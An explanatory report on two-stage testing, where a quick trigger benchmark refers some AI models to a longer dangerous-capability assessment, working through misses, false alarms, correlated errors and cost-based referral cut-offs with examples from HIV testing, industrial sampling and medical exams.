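# Two-stage capability testing: sensitive triggers followed by confirmatory assessment

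## What a two-stage assessment is

A two-stage assessment gives every case a quick first test, then gives a slower, more exact test to the cases the first cannot clear. Doctors screen for disease this way, some medical schools use a version of it to decide which students may go on to practise, and AI developers use it to decide which models need a full test for dangerous capabilities.

A developer that has just trained a language model may want to know whether it could help someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon. Overnight, a script gives the model a few hundred multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols and grades the answers. If the score is low, the developer records it and does no further testing, but a high score leads to several weeks of much more laborious work. Biologists question the model by hand, engineers give it tools and extra training to bring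 out its full ability, and novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without. The overnight benchmark is the *trigger*, the weeks of further testing are the *confirmatory assessment*, and the score at which the trigger leads to the confirmatory assessment is the *first-stage cut*.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a real example of a two-stage assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote this undated template for developers whose models trail the most advanced ones. One trigger it suggests is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on which human experts score 79% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 57.4%. METR leaves the cutoff score blank for each developer to fill in, but wants it well below expert performance because a simple benchmark is only a rough proxy for a risky capability.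 If a model reaches the cutoff, its developer must run more intensive evaluations. Until those are done, the developer doesn't know whether the model has reached the *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

### Misses and false alarms

In this report, a *positive* is a model that has the dangerous capability or a candidate who is unfit to practise. A *negative* is a model that lacks the capability or a candidate who is fit. In an invented example, developers run a fairly good trigger on 200 models, 20 of which are positive.

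| | Has the capability (positive) | Lacks the capability (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger refers the model** | 19 correctly referred | 36 false alarms |
| **Trigger clears the model** | 1 miss | 144 correctly cleared |

*Sensitivity* is the share of positives that a test flags, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of negatives that it clears, here 144 out of 180, or 80%. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are positive, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. A *miss* is a positive that the test clears, and a *false alarm* is a negative that the tester treats as a positive. The 36 models in the table are false alarms of the first stage only. Any that the confirmatory assessment also misclassifies become false alarms of the whole procedure.

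Only about a third of the referred models (19 of 55) have the capability, even though the trigger classifies most models correctly. That fraction depends heavily on prevalence. If only 2 of the 200 models had the capability, instead of 20, the same trigger would refer roughly 40 harmless models to catch those two. Developers see only the totals, 55 referrals and 145 clearances, so they can't distinguish the one missed model from the 144 that were correctly cleared.

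Research on examinations often uses "positive" to mean a pass, the reverse of its meaning in this report. Homer, Fuller and Pell (2018), in *The benefits of sequential testing*, studied a medical school in Leeds where all students sit a first set of tests and the weaker ones sit a second. In 2016, two fourth-year students failed after the second set, although they had done well enough on the first that they would probably have passed a conventional examination. Homer and colleagues call such students "false positives" of the conventional examination. This report treats the examination as a search for unfitness, so a wrongly passed student is a miss and a wrongly failed one is a false alarm. The choice is arbitrary, but it gives the more dangerous error the same name for doctors and models.

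### Three ways to refer

Designs differ in which first-stage results settle the matter at once. The range of results that leads to further assessment is the *referral band*.

In *one-sided referral* the tester clears the low scorers and refers the rest, so the band runs from the first-stage cut to the top of the scale. The overnight benchmark works this way because no score on it is enough to establish that the model is dangerous.

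Personnel psychologists have studied a similar design in which the first stage makes rejections final instead of clearances. Hanisch and Hulin (1994) examined what they call a "two-stage pre-reject" procedure, which combines ability tests with performance in training. The employer rejects the weakest applicants after the first stage and assesses the rest again, so no later stage can recover a good applicant who was rejected. With a dangerous-capability trigger, the error that can't be corrected later is clearing a model that has the capability.

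*Two-sided referral* uses the first test to decide the cases with very high or very low scores, and refers the rest to a second test. Barone, Boldt and Rock (1968), in *A Two Stage Decision Approach to the Selection Problem*, worked out a version for selecting applicants. High scorers are accepted, low scorers are rejected, and those in between take a second test. They set the cutoffs so that the accepted applicants would perform as well as possible, given the number of places to fill. Their calculations suggested that this would save considerable testing time with little or no loss of validity, but the results were theoretical and did not come from a trial on real applicants. A developer using a two-sided rule for AI models could treat a model with a very high score as dangerous without further testing, which could be sensible if the safeguards cost less than the weeks of expert work.

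*Fully sequential testing* has no fixed stages. After each item, the tester decides whether to stop or ask another. Weitzman's *Sequential Testing for Selection* describes applicants who answer one question at a time at a computer terminal until their answers justify acceptance or rejection, at error rates the employer has set beforehand. In simulations with 1,000 fictitious students, the average test length ranged from 5 to 47 items, depending on the conditions.

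"Two-stage testing" has another meaning in education, where it has little to do with referral and aims to measure each student more precisely. In Bock and Zimowski's (1998) *Feasibility Studies of Two-Stage Testing in Large-Scale Educational Assessment*, every student took both parts. The first part set the difficulty of the second, and the final score drew on the answers to both.

### Origins in factories, hiring and blood tests

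Much of the statistical theory comes from the inspection of telephone parts. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, showed how a buyer could judge a batch of goods from a sample at the least expense. The buyer inspects a sample, accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defects, and otherwise inspects every remaining piece. This is one-sided referral, with the full inspection as the confirmatory stage.

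In the double sampling plans in Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), the inspector accepts the batch if the first sample has very few defects and inspects all of it if there are very many. If the count falls between the two limits, the inspector draws a second sample and decides on the combined total. For most of the plans useful in practice, this reduced the amount of inspection by more than 10% compared with single sampling, and sometimes by as much as 50%. But drawing a second sample interrupts work and means handling the goods again, and Dodge and Romig found that these expenses frequently made single sampling cheaper overall.

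Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* dates double sampling to 1929. The 1941 paper presents double sampling as an extension of the earlier theory. According to Armitage, Walter Bartky extended it to many stages in 1943, while Abraham Wald was developing a general theory for testing military equipment. In Wald's 1945 paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the number of observations is not fixed in advance. The investigator chooses a tolerable risk for each of the two possible errors and collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to act on.

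Employers had tried something similar earlier, without the mathematics. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s, describes giving the best test first, hiring or rejecting the applicant if the score is clear, and giving more tests if it is not. The manual concludes that this had "little to recommend it over a total score", which is fair as far as prediction goes, because a total score uses more evidence about each person. The reason to stop early is to reduce the cost of testing. The manual also advises that anyone hired early should still finish the series, so that the employer can later check the predictions against complete records. *Psychological tests and personnel decisions* (Cronbach and Gleser, 1957) instead treats a test as a step towards a decision, and weighs the cost of gathering more information against the benefit of a better decision.

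Two-step testing for HIV is probably the most familiar medical example. From the second half of the 1980s, laboratories ran an inexpensive antibody test on every blood sample and repeated it on any sample that reacted. They then confirmed the result with a Western blot, a slower test that shows which of the virus's proteins a patient's antibodies bind to. Many laboratories have since replaced the Western blot with newer tests but kept the order of the steps.

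### Replacing the first result or adding to it

Two procedures can refer exactly the same cases for confirmation and still reach different verdicts, because they use the first result differently after referral. In the HIV procedure, the confirmatory test result replaces the first result. A patient whose confirmatory test is clearly negative gets a negative verdict, even if the first test reacted strongly. Likewise, in the opening case, the benchmark score no longer affects the verdict once the experts begin their assessment.

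Double sampling adds the second sample's results to the first's. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, the inspector accepts a batch if the first sample has no more than one defect. After a second sample, the inspector accepts the batch if the two samples together have no more than seven. So a batch with two defects in its first sample can pass with up to five in its second, but a batch with six in its first can have only one more. If the second sample replaced the first, both batches would have the same limit on defects in the second sample.

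The Leeds examination also pools results, basing the pass or fail decision on everything the student has done in both parts. The second part follows within 15 working days, and the school does not try to coach students in between. Homer and colleagues stress that the second part is not a resit, in which a bad first performance would no longer count.

Pooling makes good use of the evidence when both stages measure the same thing in the same units, as two samples of lamps do. Otherwise it is harder to justify, because there is no obvious way to add a multiple-choice score to the results of a laboratory experiment with novices, and an error in the first measurement would carry over into the verdict. For instance, if the benchmark questions had leaked into the model's training data, the inflated score would count against the model twice, in the referral and in the total. Replacement avoids that,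 but it discards whatever the first stage measured correctly and makes the decision depend entirely on the second.

### Why testers put up with false alarms

In the table above, 36 of the 55 confirmatory assessments go to models that turn out to be harmless, but the trigger still spares the developers 145 of the 200 long examinations they would need to assess every model in full. A false alarm at the first stage leads to some weeks' work on a better test, which will usually correct the error. The procedure does not correct a miss, because it tests that model no further. A tester who has to choose between the two errors at the first stage will therefore normally choose a false alarm.

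Removing nearly all false alarms can also take more inspection than tolerating some. Dodge and Romig considered batches of 1,000 pieces, with 0.45% defective in normal production, and required every plan to have the same 10% chance of accepting a batch that was 3% defective. With a sample of 75 and no defects allowed, 28.7% of normal batches went on to an unnecessary full inspection, and the inspector examined 340 pieces per batch on average. A sample of 325 with six defects allowed almost eliminated these full inspections, but the average fell only to 325 because every batch needed the larger sample. The plan with the lowest average, 205 pieces, used a sample of 170, allowed two defects, and sent 4.2% of normal batches to full inspection.

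A 10% chance of accepting a bad batch is tolerable for lamps but would be alarming when the risk is biological weapons. Dodge and Romig similarly noted that sampling may not be suitable when a characteristic is vital to the product and inspecting every piece is feasible. A trigger for dangerous capabilities has to miss far less often than their plans did, and with a crude test that usually means more false alarms.

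The savings from a two-stage assessment also depend on the first stage clearing most cases. Dodge and Romig warned that when ordinary production was poor, so many batches would go to full inspection that sampling would probably not be worthwhile. Similarly, if nearly every new model scores high enough on a benchmark to trigger the confirmatory assessment, the benchmark saves the developer almost no work.

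## How misses and false alarms divide between the stages

In a one-sided design, a model counts as dangerous only if the trigger refers it and the confirmatory assessment also flags it. A harmless model becomes a false alarm only when both stages get it wrong, but a mistake at either stage makes a dangerous model a miss. Medical researchers call this arrangement serial testing. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that a first test with poor sensitivity harms the whole sequence, even if the second test is very sensitive.

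### If the two stages err independently

Let Se1 and Sp1 be the sensitivity and specificity of the trigger, and Se2 and Sp2 those of the confirmatory assessment. The simplest assumption is that the two stages err independently. The confirmatory assessment would then be equally likely to recognise a dangerous model whether the trigger had referred it or cleared it, and the same goes for harmless models.

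The trigger refers a fraction Se1 of the dangerous models, and the confirmatory assessment flags a fraction Se2 of those, so the fractions multiply:

Net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

Among harmless models, the trigger wrongly refers a fraction 1 − Sp1, and the confirmatory assessment wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp2 of those. The procedure clears all the others:

Net specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2)

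Net sensitivity can't be higher than that of the less sensitive stage, and net specificity can't be lower than that of the more specific stage. Adding a confirmatory assessment can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't reduce the number of misses and may increase it.

Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous. The trigger has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.70, and the confirmatory assessment has 0.95 for both. The table gives averages over many repetitions, so it contains fractions of a model.

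| | 10 dangerous models | 190 harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger clears** | 0.20 | 133 |
| **Trigger refers** | 9.80 | 57 |
| **Confirmatory assessment then clears** | 0.49 | 54.15 |
| **Confirmatory assessment then flags** | 9.31 | 2.85 |

The trigger refers about 67 models, of which only 15% are dangerous. The confirmatory assessment reduces false alarms from 57 to about 3, for a net specificity of 0.985, and 77% of the models still flagged are dangerous. It also raises expected misses from 0.2 to about 0.7, for a net sensitivity of 0.931.

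If misses are independent, an average of 0.7 misses among the ten dangerous models means a 51% chance of missing at least one, compared with 18% for the trigger alone.

Most of these misses, about 0.5 of the 0.7, happen in the confirmatory assessment. Perfect sensitivity in the trigger would reduce the total only to 0.5, while perfect sensitivity in the confirmatory assessment would reduce it to 0.2. So once a developer has a sensitive trigger, further work on sensitivity is more useful in the second stage.

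The developer could instead skip the trigger and give all 200 models the confirmatory assessment. That would produce 0.5 expected misses and 9.5 expected false alarms. The two-stage procedure requires 133 fewer long assessments and produces nearly seven fewer expected false alarms, but about 0.2 more expected misses.

When the first test has low sensitivity, most misses come from the first stage instead. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated COVID-19 testing for 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected. Everyone took a rapid antigen test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. Those who tested positive then took a laboratory PCR test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The PCR test cut false alarms from 2,400 to 48, but the procedure missed 7,400 infected people. The rapid test missed 6,000 of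 them and the PCR test missed 1,400, so even a perfect PCR test would have left 6,000 infections undetected.

Pokharel and colleagues also simulated the opposite rule, which gives the PCR test to everyone who tests negative on the rapid test. This rule recovers first-stage misses and found 19,400 of the 20,000 infected people, but it produced 3,952 false alarms and needed 83,600 PCR tests instead of 16,400. A developer could likewise examine every model that the trigger clears, but would lose most of the saving that justified the trigger.

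The 77% depends on how common dangerous models are, as does the corresponding share for a trigger alone. If only 2 of the 200 models were dangerous, the 77% would fall to 39%.

A third stage would raise that percentage but again add misses. A presentation on HIV testing, ASLM's *Evidence and rationale for using WHO HIV testing strategies and algorithm* (2023), works through an example of 100,000 blood samples, 5,000 of them positive, using tests with 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity. One test finds 4,950 of the positives and gives 1,900 false alarms. Requiring a second positive result leaves 4,901 true positives and 38 false alarms, and requiring a third leaves 4,851 and about one. The third test removes 37 false alarms and adds 50 misses. The World Health Organization (WHO) still recommends three tests because a wrong HIV diagnosis can do serious harm. For dangerous models, the third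 test looks like a bad trade, although that depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### When both stages err on the same models

The two stages' errors are rarely independent, although assuming so makes the calculation easy. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024), a paper on comparing diagnostic tests, calls the assumption unrealistic. One reason, which applies to almost any capability test, is that the capability threshold divides a continuous scale in two. Both stages are more likely to err on models near the threshold, missing those just above it and mistaking those just below it for dangerous ones. Fanshawe and colleagues note that dividing a continuous trait in this way can make two tests' results correlate within each group, even if their measurement errors are unrelated.

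Statisticians allow for this by adding a covariance to each formula. The covariance is the share of models that both stages flag, minus the share that both would flag if their errors were independent. Dangerous models have one covariance, cD, and harmless models have another, cH:

Net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + cD

Net specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2) + cH]

Fanshawe and colleagues trace this form to a 1985 paper by Vacek. To estimate a covariance, a tester runs both tests on the same cases and counts how many each test flags and how many both flag. The documentation for *rsu.dxtest*, a function in the statistical software package epiR, includes an example in which two tests detect 78.4% and 92.6% of the positives. If the tests were independent, 72.6% of the positives would test positive on both. In the example 76.1% did, so the covariance is 0.761 − 0.726 = 0.035.

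The accuracy of each stage limits how large the covariances can be. In the 200-model example, the confirmatory assessment would flag only 95% of the dangerous models even if it received all of them, so net sensitivity can't exceed 0.95. It is lowest, at 0.93, when the 2% that the trigger misses and the 5% that the confirmatory assessment would miss don't overlap. Expected misses therefore lie between 0.5 and 0.7, whatever the correlation.

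False alarms can vary much more. The confirmatory assessment would wrongly flag 5% of the harmless models, or 9.5 of the 190. The number of false alarms that remain can range from zero, if the trigger clears all of those models, to 9.5, if it refers them all. The upper figure is more than three times the number expected if the two stages' errors were independent.

The next table includes a case between independence and the greatest possible overlap. The correlation in the middle column is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and it is the same for dangerous and harmless models.

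| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected misses** | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| **Expected false alarms** | 2.9 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| **Share of flagged models that are dangerous** | 77% | 59% | 50% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the false alarms. With the greatest possible overlap, the verdicts are the same as if every model had gone straight to the confirmatory assessment. The trigger still saves 133 assessments, but it no longer prevents any false alarms.

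Overlap between the stages' errors reduces misses, because a dangerous model that both stages would miss counts as one miss, while the same two errors on different models would count as two. Overlap also increases false alarms, which occur only when both stages wrongly flag the same model. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes this second effect in livestock testing, where serial testing is less specific than the simple formula predicts if the two tests tend to give false alarms on the same animals.

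Two-stage testing therefore provides defence in depth against false alarms but not against misses. Safety engineers use that term for layered protection in which an accident happens only if every layer fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 10% if their failures are perfectly correlated, and one in ten billion if they are independent.

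Dependence also changes how well the confirmatory assessment performs on the models referred to it. Its specificity is 95% over all 190 harmless models, but only the 57 that the trigger wrongly flagged reach it. If the two stages' false alarms overlapped as much as possible, it would wrongly flag 9.5 of those 57, a specificity of 83%. A developer who measures the confirmatory assessment's accuracy on referred models can go back to multiplying the two stages' rates, because the measured figures already include the dependence.

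### How much medical tests overlap

Using the same test twice is the most obvious way to get correlated errors. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed repeat results from a test that looks for blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Among 1,299 patients without cancer, the test gave 129 false alarms the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had both, but 63 did. A clinic that confirmed positive results by repeating the test would therefore have kept about half of its false alarms. The test missed one cancer the first time and missed it again the second time, but the study included only ten patients with cancer, too few to conclude much about misses.

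Different tests can overlap too. *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests* (Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues, 1994) reports measurements of several thyroid hormones in 441 people with healthy thyroids and 112 with underactive ones. Two of the tests measured the same hormone, but one measured all of it and the other only the part not bound to proteins in the blood. The table shows what happens if doctors diagnose an underactive thyroid only when both results are abnormal. The last row assumes 81 healthy people for every patient.

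| | Prediction from independence | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| **Net sensitivity** | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| **Net specificity** | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| **Share of positive diagnoses that are correct** | 73.5% | 35.1% |

Sensitivity was better than predicted and specificity worse, consistent with the covariance formulas. The small drop in specificity means that false alarms rose from about 0.2% to 1.4% of healthy people. Because healthy people greatly outnumber patients, most positive diagnoses would be wrong, with an estimated 35.1% correct. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 22.6% to 62.4%, but the whole range is below the prediction.

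The two tests correlated only weakly among healthy people, at 0.28, and strongly among patients, at 0.81. When Chiecchio and colleagues put these correlations into a mathematical model, it still predicted that 51% of positive diagnoses would be correct. They suggest that the average correlation among healthy people was a poor guide to the few with abnormal results, who cause all the false alarms. Their rule of thumb is to reject independence if the correlation is above 0.3 or if the tests' sensitivity or specificity is below 95%. Judged by the healthy group alone, this pair would have passed. A weak correlation across all of a developer's harmless models is therefore probably not very reassuring.

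HIV testing suggests one reason why false alarms overlap between tests. Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, tried eight rapid tests on samples from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa. Among 1,474 negative samples, Determine gave 124 false alarms and Vikia gave 61. If the errors were independent, about 5 samples would have caused false alarms on both tests, but 46 did. The researchers had deliberately included samples with inconclusive earlier results, which may have inflated the counts, though probably not by enough to explain a ninefold difference. One possible cause they mention is that manufacturers increasingly use the same antigens, the viral proteins to which a patient's antibodies bind, in different products. A sample that reacts wrongly to one product may then react wrongly to another.

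A third product, Stat-Pak, also shared most of its errors with Determine, but it made only ten. Using it to confirm Determine's positive results would have left 6 false alarms, compared with 46 for Vikia. So a very specific confirmatory test limits false alarms even when its errors overlap heavily with those of the first test. The same limit keeps false alarms in the 200-model example from exceeding 9.5.

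### Shared questions and shared weak elicitation

If a benchmark question used in both stages has leaked into a model's training data, it can have much the same effect as a shared antigen. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the public questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, may overlap with the training data of newer models.

Suppose that 19 of the 190 harmless models have memorised a public benchmark. The trigger refers all 19, together with 38 of the others, which makes 57 as before. The confirmatory assessment reuses some of the same questions, so it wrongly flags 32% of the models that memorised the benchmark but only 2% of the rest. Its specificity across all 190 harmless models is still 95%, but it now leaves 6.8 false alarms instead of 2.9, about six of them from the 19 models with memorised answers.

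New questions in the second stage would help identify false alarms caused by memorised benchmark answers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats an earlier recommendation to start with quick open benchmarks and, if the score suggests dangerous ability, bring in a red team of experts to probe the model interactively. Red teams can use sensitive details that public benchmarks leave out, so memorised answers should be of little use to the model.

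Weak *elicitation*, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's full ability, mainly affects the dangerous models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, that models that fail without tools or other aids often succeed with them. If a developer uses the same simple prompts in both stages, a model that needs more help may look harmless in both.

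Suppose that one of the ten dangerous models in the example shows its ability only with tools and a long working time, which neither stage fully provides. The trigger has an 80% chance of referring it, and if it does, the confirmatory assessment has a 50% chance of flagging it. Both stages always detect the other nine. The average sensitivities are still 0.98 and 0.95, and expected misses fall slightly, from 0.69 to 0.60. But that one model has a 60% chance of being missed. If the next ten dangerous models were all like it, the procedure would miss six of them on average.

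Correlation between the stages reduces misses only if each stage's sensitivity stays the same, so it is not a reliable benefit. Weak elicitation in both stages can lower both sensitivities together, and a developer who measured them on models whose capabilities were easy to elicit would not notice.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) derives the covariance that a hidden factor like this creates between two tests. When the factor divides the positives into two groups, the covariance depends on the difference it makes to the first test's sensitivity multiplied by the difference it makes to the second's, so removing its effect on one test eliminates the covariance. In the example, full elicitation in the confirmatory assessment would do this and cut expected misses to 0.2. The trigger would still have a 20% chance of clearing the difficult model.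 In the paper's simulations, ignoring the dependence usually caused little bias, even when the hidden factor had a moderate effect. That is somewhat reassuring, but tools and working time can have a much larger effect, since they can determine whether a model fails or succeeds.

AI graders are another possible source of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 language models and the other 71. The models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so among more accurate models. Grading a test for dangerous capabilities differs from answering multiple-choice questions, so the correlation may not be the same size for graders. Still, a developer who uses similar models to grade both stages shouldn't assume that one grader will catch the other's mistakes.

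Making the stages as different as possible isn't a complete solution either. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) notes that errors can correlate negatively when two tests recognise different groups of patients. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test and an antibody test for the coronavirus. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the PCR test is likely to be negative, so a doctor who requires two positive results could miss people both early and late in the illness.

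A benchmark of written knowledge followed by a test of practical skill might have a similar problem if some dangerous models do well on only one of them. This hardly matters in the 200-model example because both stages are so sensitive. If each stage had a sensitivity of 0.70, the procedure would miss 5.1 of the ten dangerous models if the errors were independent, 3 if they overlapped as much as possible, and 6 if they overlapped as little as possible. The two stages need to test for the same capability but have different sources of error.

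Health authorities check for shared false alarms before they choose a sequence of HIV tests. Under the protocol in WHO's *Toolkit to optimize HIV testing algorithms*, laboratories run the candidate products on samples they have already found to be negative, and look for samples that react to more than one product. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 14 countries, nine of which found at least one pair of products with shared false alarms. Three pairs that shared false alarms in Mali shared none in Zambia. AI developers could similarly run both stages on models they have good reason to think harmless, such as older and weaker ones. They would probably have to repeat the exercise as models change.

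## Setting the first-stage cut

A developer can make almost any trigger more sensitive by lowering its first-stage cut, but this also produces more false alarms. How low to set the cut depends on how serious misses and false alarms are, and how well the confirmatory assessment can correct the false alarms.

### The referral band

After the trigger, the developer can clear the model, refer it, or *restrict* it, which means applying the stronger safeguards without further testing. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given its first-stage result. M is the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and k the cost of one confirmatory assessment, including the delay. Se2 and Sp2 are the sensitivity and specificity of that assessment, measured on referred models. The expected losses are:

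Clear: p × M

Restrict: (1 − p) × F

Refer: k + p(1 − Se2)M + (1 − p)(1 − Sp2)F

A developer who refers the model pays k for certain, and may still end up with a miss or a false alarm if the confirmatory assessment is wrong. Setting the losses equal in pairs gives the two ends of the referral band. Referring is better than clearing if p is above

Lower limit = (k + (1 − Sp2)F) / (Se2·M + (1 − Sp2)F)

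and better than restricting if p is below

Upper limit = (Sp2·F − k) / (Sp2·F + (1 − Se2)M)

The method comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold for doctors choosing between withholding treatment, testing further and treating at once. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas equivalent to the two above, and its k includes any harm the test does to the patient.

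Suppose a miss carries a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a confirmatory assessment 1, and that the assessment's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Loss if cleared | Loss if referred | Loss if restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.0 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| **5%** | 5.0 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| **9.1%** | 9.1 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| **30%** | 30.0 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| **70%** | 70.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

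The lower limit is 1.5/95.5, or about 1.6%, and the upper limit is 8.5/14.5, or about 59%. Without a second stage, the developer could only clear or restrict a model, and would switch between the two at F/(F + M), which is 9.1%. The second stage therefore makes it worth stopping models that are almost six times less likely to be dangerous. This is because restricting a harmless model carries a loss of 10, while referring one carries an average loss of only 1.5, made up of 1 for the assessment and 0.5 for the 5% chance that the assessment wrongly leads to restriction.

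Cervical screening has a band of about this width. Under a guideline described in *Persistent High-Risk HPV Positivity Without Confirmed CIN2+*, doctors refer a patient for colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, once the estimated risk of severe precancer or cancer reaches 4%. Immediate treatment becomes acceptable at 25% and preferable at 60%. A patient who tests positive for a high-risk virus but has normal-looking cells has a risk of 2.1%, so the doctor repeats the test after a year. AI developers can also retest later, although a model they have already released could do harm in the meantime.

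### From a probability to a score

A trigger produces a score, so the developer must find the score that corresponds to a 1.6% probability that the model is dangerous. That depends on how common dangerous models are and how much more often they get that score than harmless models do. This second ratio is the slope of the ROC curve, which plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut. In an appendix on screening, the National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information* (2005) places the best cut for a single test where this slope reaches a particular value, which is 1.9 with the costs above and 10 dangerous models among 200. Adding the second stage lowers it to 0.3.

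Suppose that scores for dangerous and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, and that dangerous models score two standard deviations higher on average. A single-stage test with its cut at 9.1% would catch 75% of dangerous models and clear 91% of harmless ones. A trigger with its cut at 1.6% would catch 94% of dangerous models but clear only 66% of harmless ones. Both tests use the same questions, so the extra sensitivity comes entirely from accepting more false alarms.

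Lower prevalence raises the cut, which may seem backwards. If only 1% of models were dangerous, instead of 5%, a model with a given score would be less likely to be dangerous. The 1.6% limit would then correspond to a higher score, and the trigger would catch only 78% of dangerous models. This is reasonable if the prevalence estimate is right, but a developer who wrongly assumes that danger is rare will set the cut too high.

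### How the costs move the band

As confirmation becomes more expensive, the band narrows from both ends. At k = 5 it runs from 5.8% to 31%, and it vanishes when k reaches

(Se2 + Sp2 − 1) × M × F / (M + F)

which is about 8.2 in the example. Above that, the developer should clear models below 9.1% and restrict the rest. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, calls this point the "maximal test cost". Free confirmation would not justify referring everything, either. At k = 0 the lower limit is still 0.5%, because the assessment would wrongly flag some of the harmless models it received.

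The whole band moves down when a miss does more harm. If M is 1,000 instead of 100, the band runs from 0.16% to 14%. The developer should then restrict a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous without running the confirmatory assessment, because a 5% risk that the assessment misses the danger is now too high. When misses are very harmful, the second stage is mainly useful for models that look fairly safe.

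These limits are calculated as if the confirmatory assessment were a yes-or-no test of fixed accuracy. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this makes the band too narrow when the second test gives a graded result. The tester can then require stronger evidence of danger for a model that looked safe at the first stage, and weaker evidence for one that looked dangerous. If the second stage in the example also produced bell-shaped scores, adjusting its cut in this way would widen the band from 1.6–59% to about 1.3–82%. Most of the change is at the top, where a developer using the simple formula would restrict some models that should have had the confirmatory assessment first.

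### Rules that testers use instead

Few testers write down M, F and k. The next table shows how several simpler rules would perform on the 200 models above, 10 of which are dangerous, if trigger scores follow a bell curve and the two stages err independently. The misses in the table include those made by the confirmatory assessment.

| Rule | Models referred | Expected misses | Total expected cost |
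|---|---|---|---|
| **No second stage, cut at 9.1%** | 0 | 2.5 | 426 |
| **Confirm every model** | 200 | 0.5 | 345 |
| **Refer between 1.6% and 59%** | 71 | 0.9 | 201 |
| **Refer enough for 95% trigger sensitivity** | 78 | 1.0 | 210 |
| **Refer enough for 99% trigger sensitivity** | 129 | 0.6 | 248 |
| **Refer the 30 highest scorers** | 30 | 2.5 | 291 |
| **Refer 30 models from a narrower band** | 30 | 1.8 | 257 |

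One rule is to *fix a minimum sensitivity* and accept however many referrals follow. Public health bodies often set such targets for test makers. The targets agreed for a tuberculosis triage test in 2014 were, ideally, 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and WHO (2025) has since updated its targets for tuberculosis screening. The rule needs no estimate of prevalence, and at 95% it does almost as well here as the calculated band. But the choice between 95% and 99% depends on a judgment the rule leaves unstated, which is how much worse a miss is than an extra assessment. Going from 95% to 99% takes 51 more assessments and prevents about 0.4 of a miss. That isn't worth it if a miss is as bad as 100 assessments, but clearly is if it is as bad as 1,000.

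Another way to set the cut is to *minimise weighted loss on past data*. In *Sequential testing in the assessment of clinical skills*, Muijtjens and colleagues (2000) treated the first day of two-day examinations at Maastricht as a screening test. A student who passed the first day had a better than 96% chance of passing overall, but fewer than 60% of those who failed it would have failed overall. Failing the screen was therefore weak evidence of unfitness, and the best cuts were strict, at 75% for students in the first four years and 80% for those in the sixth. With these cuts, 26% and 11% of students respectively would have needed the second day, and the misses among those excused from it were 0.2% and zero.

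Researchers then disagreed over how to weigh the errors. In ordinary ROC analysis, the tester balances misses against people wrongly flagged. In *ROC and Loss Function Analysis in Sequential Testing*, Muijtjens, Van Luijk and Van Der Vleuten (2006) argue that a good student who fails the screen has not been wrongly judged, because the complete test still determines the result. They minimise a weighted sum of misses and *all* referrals. Regehr and Colliver had argued in 2003 that ROC analysis and this loss calculation are equivalent under certain conditions. Muijtjens and colleagues challenge those conditions and conclude that ROC analysis works only if the tester modifies it to match the loss calculation.

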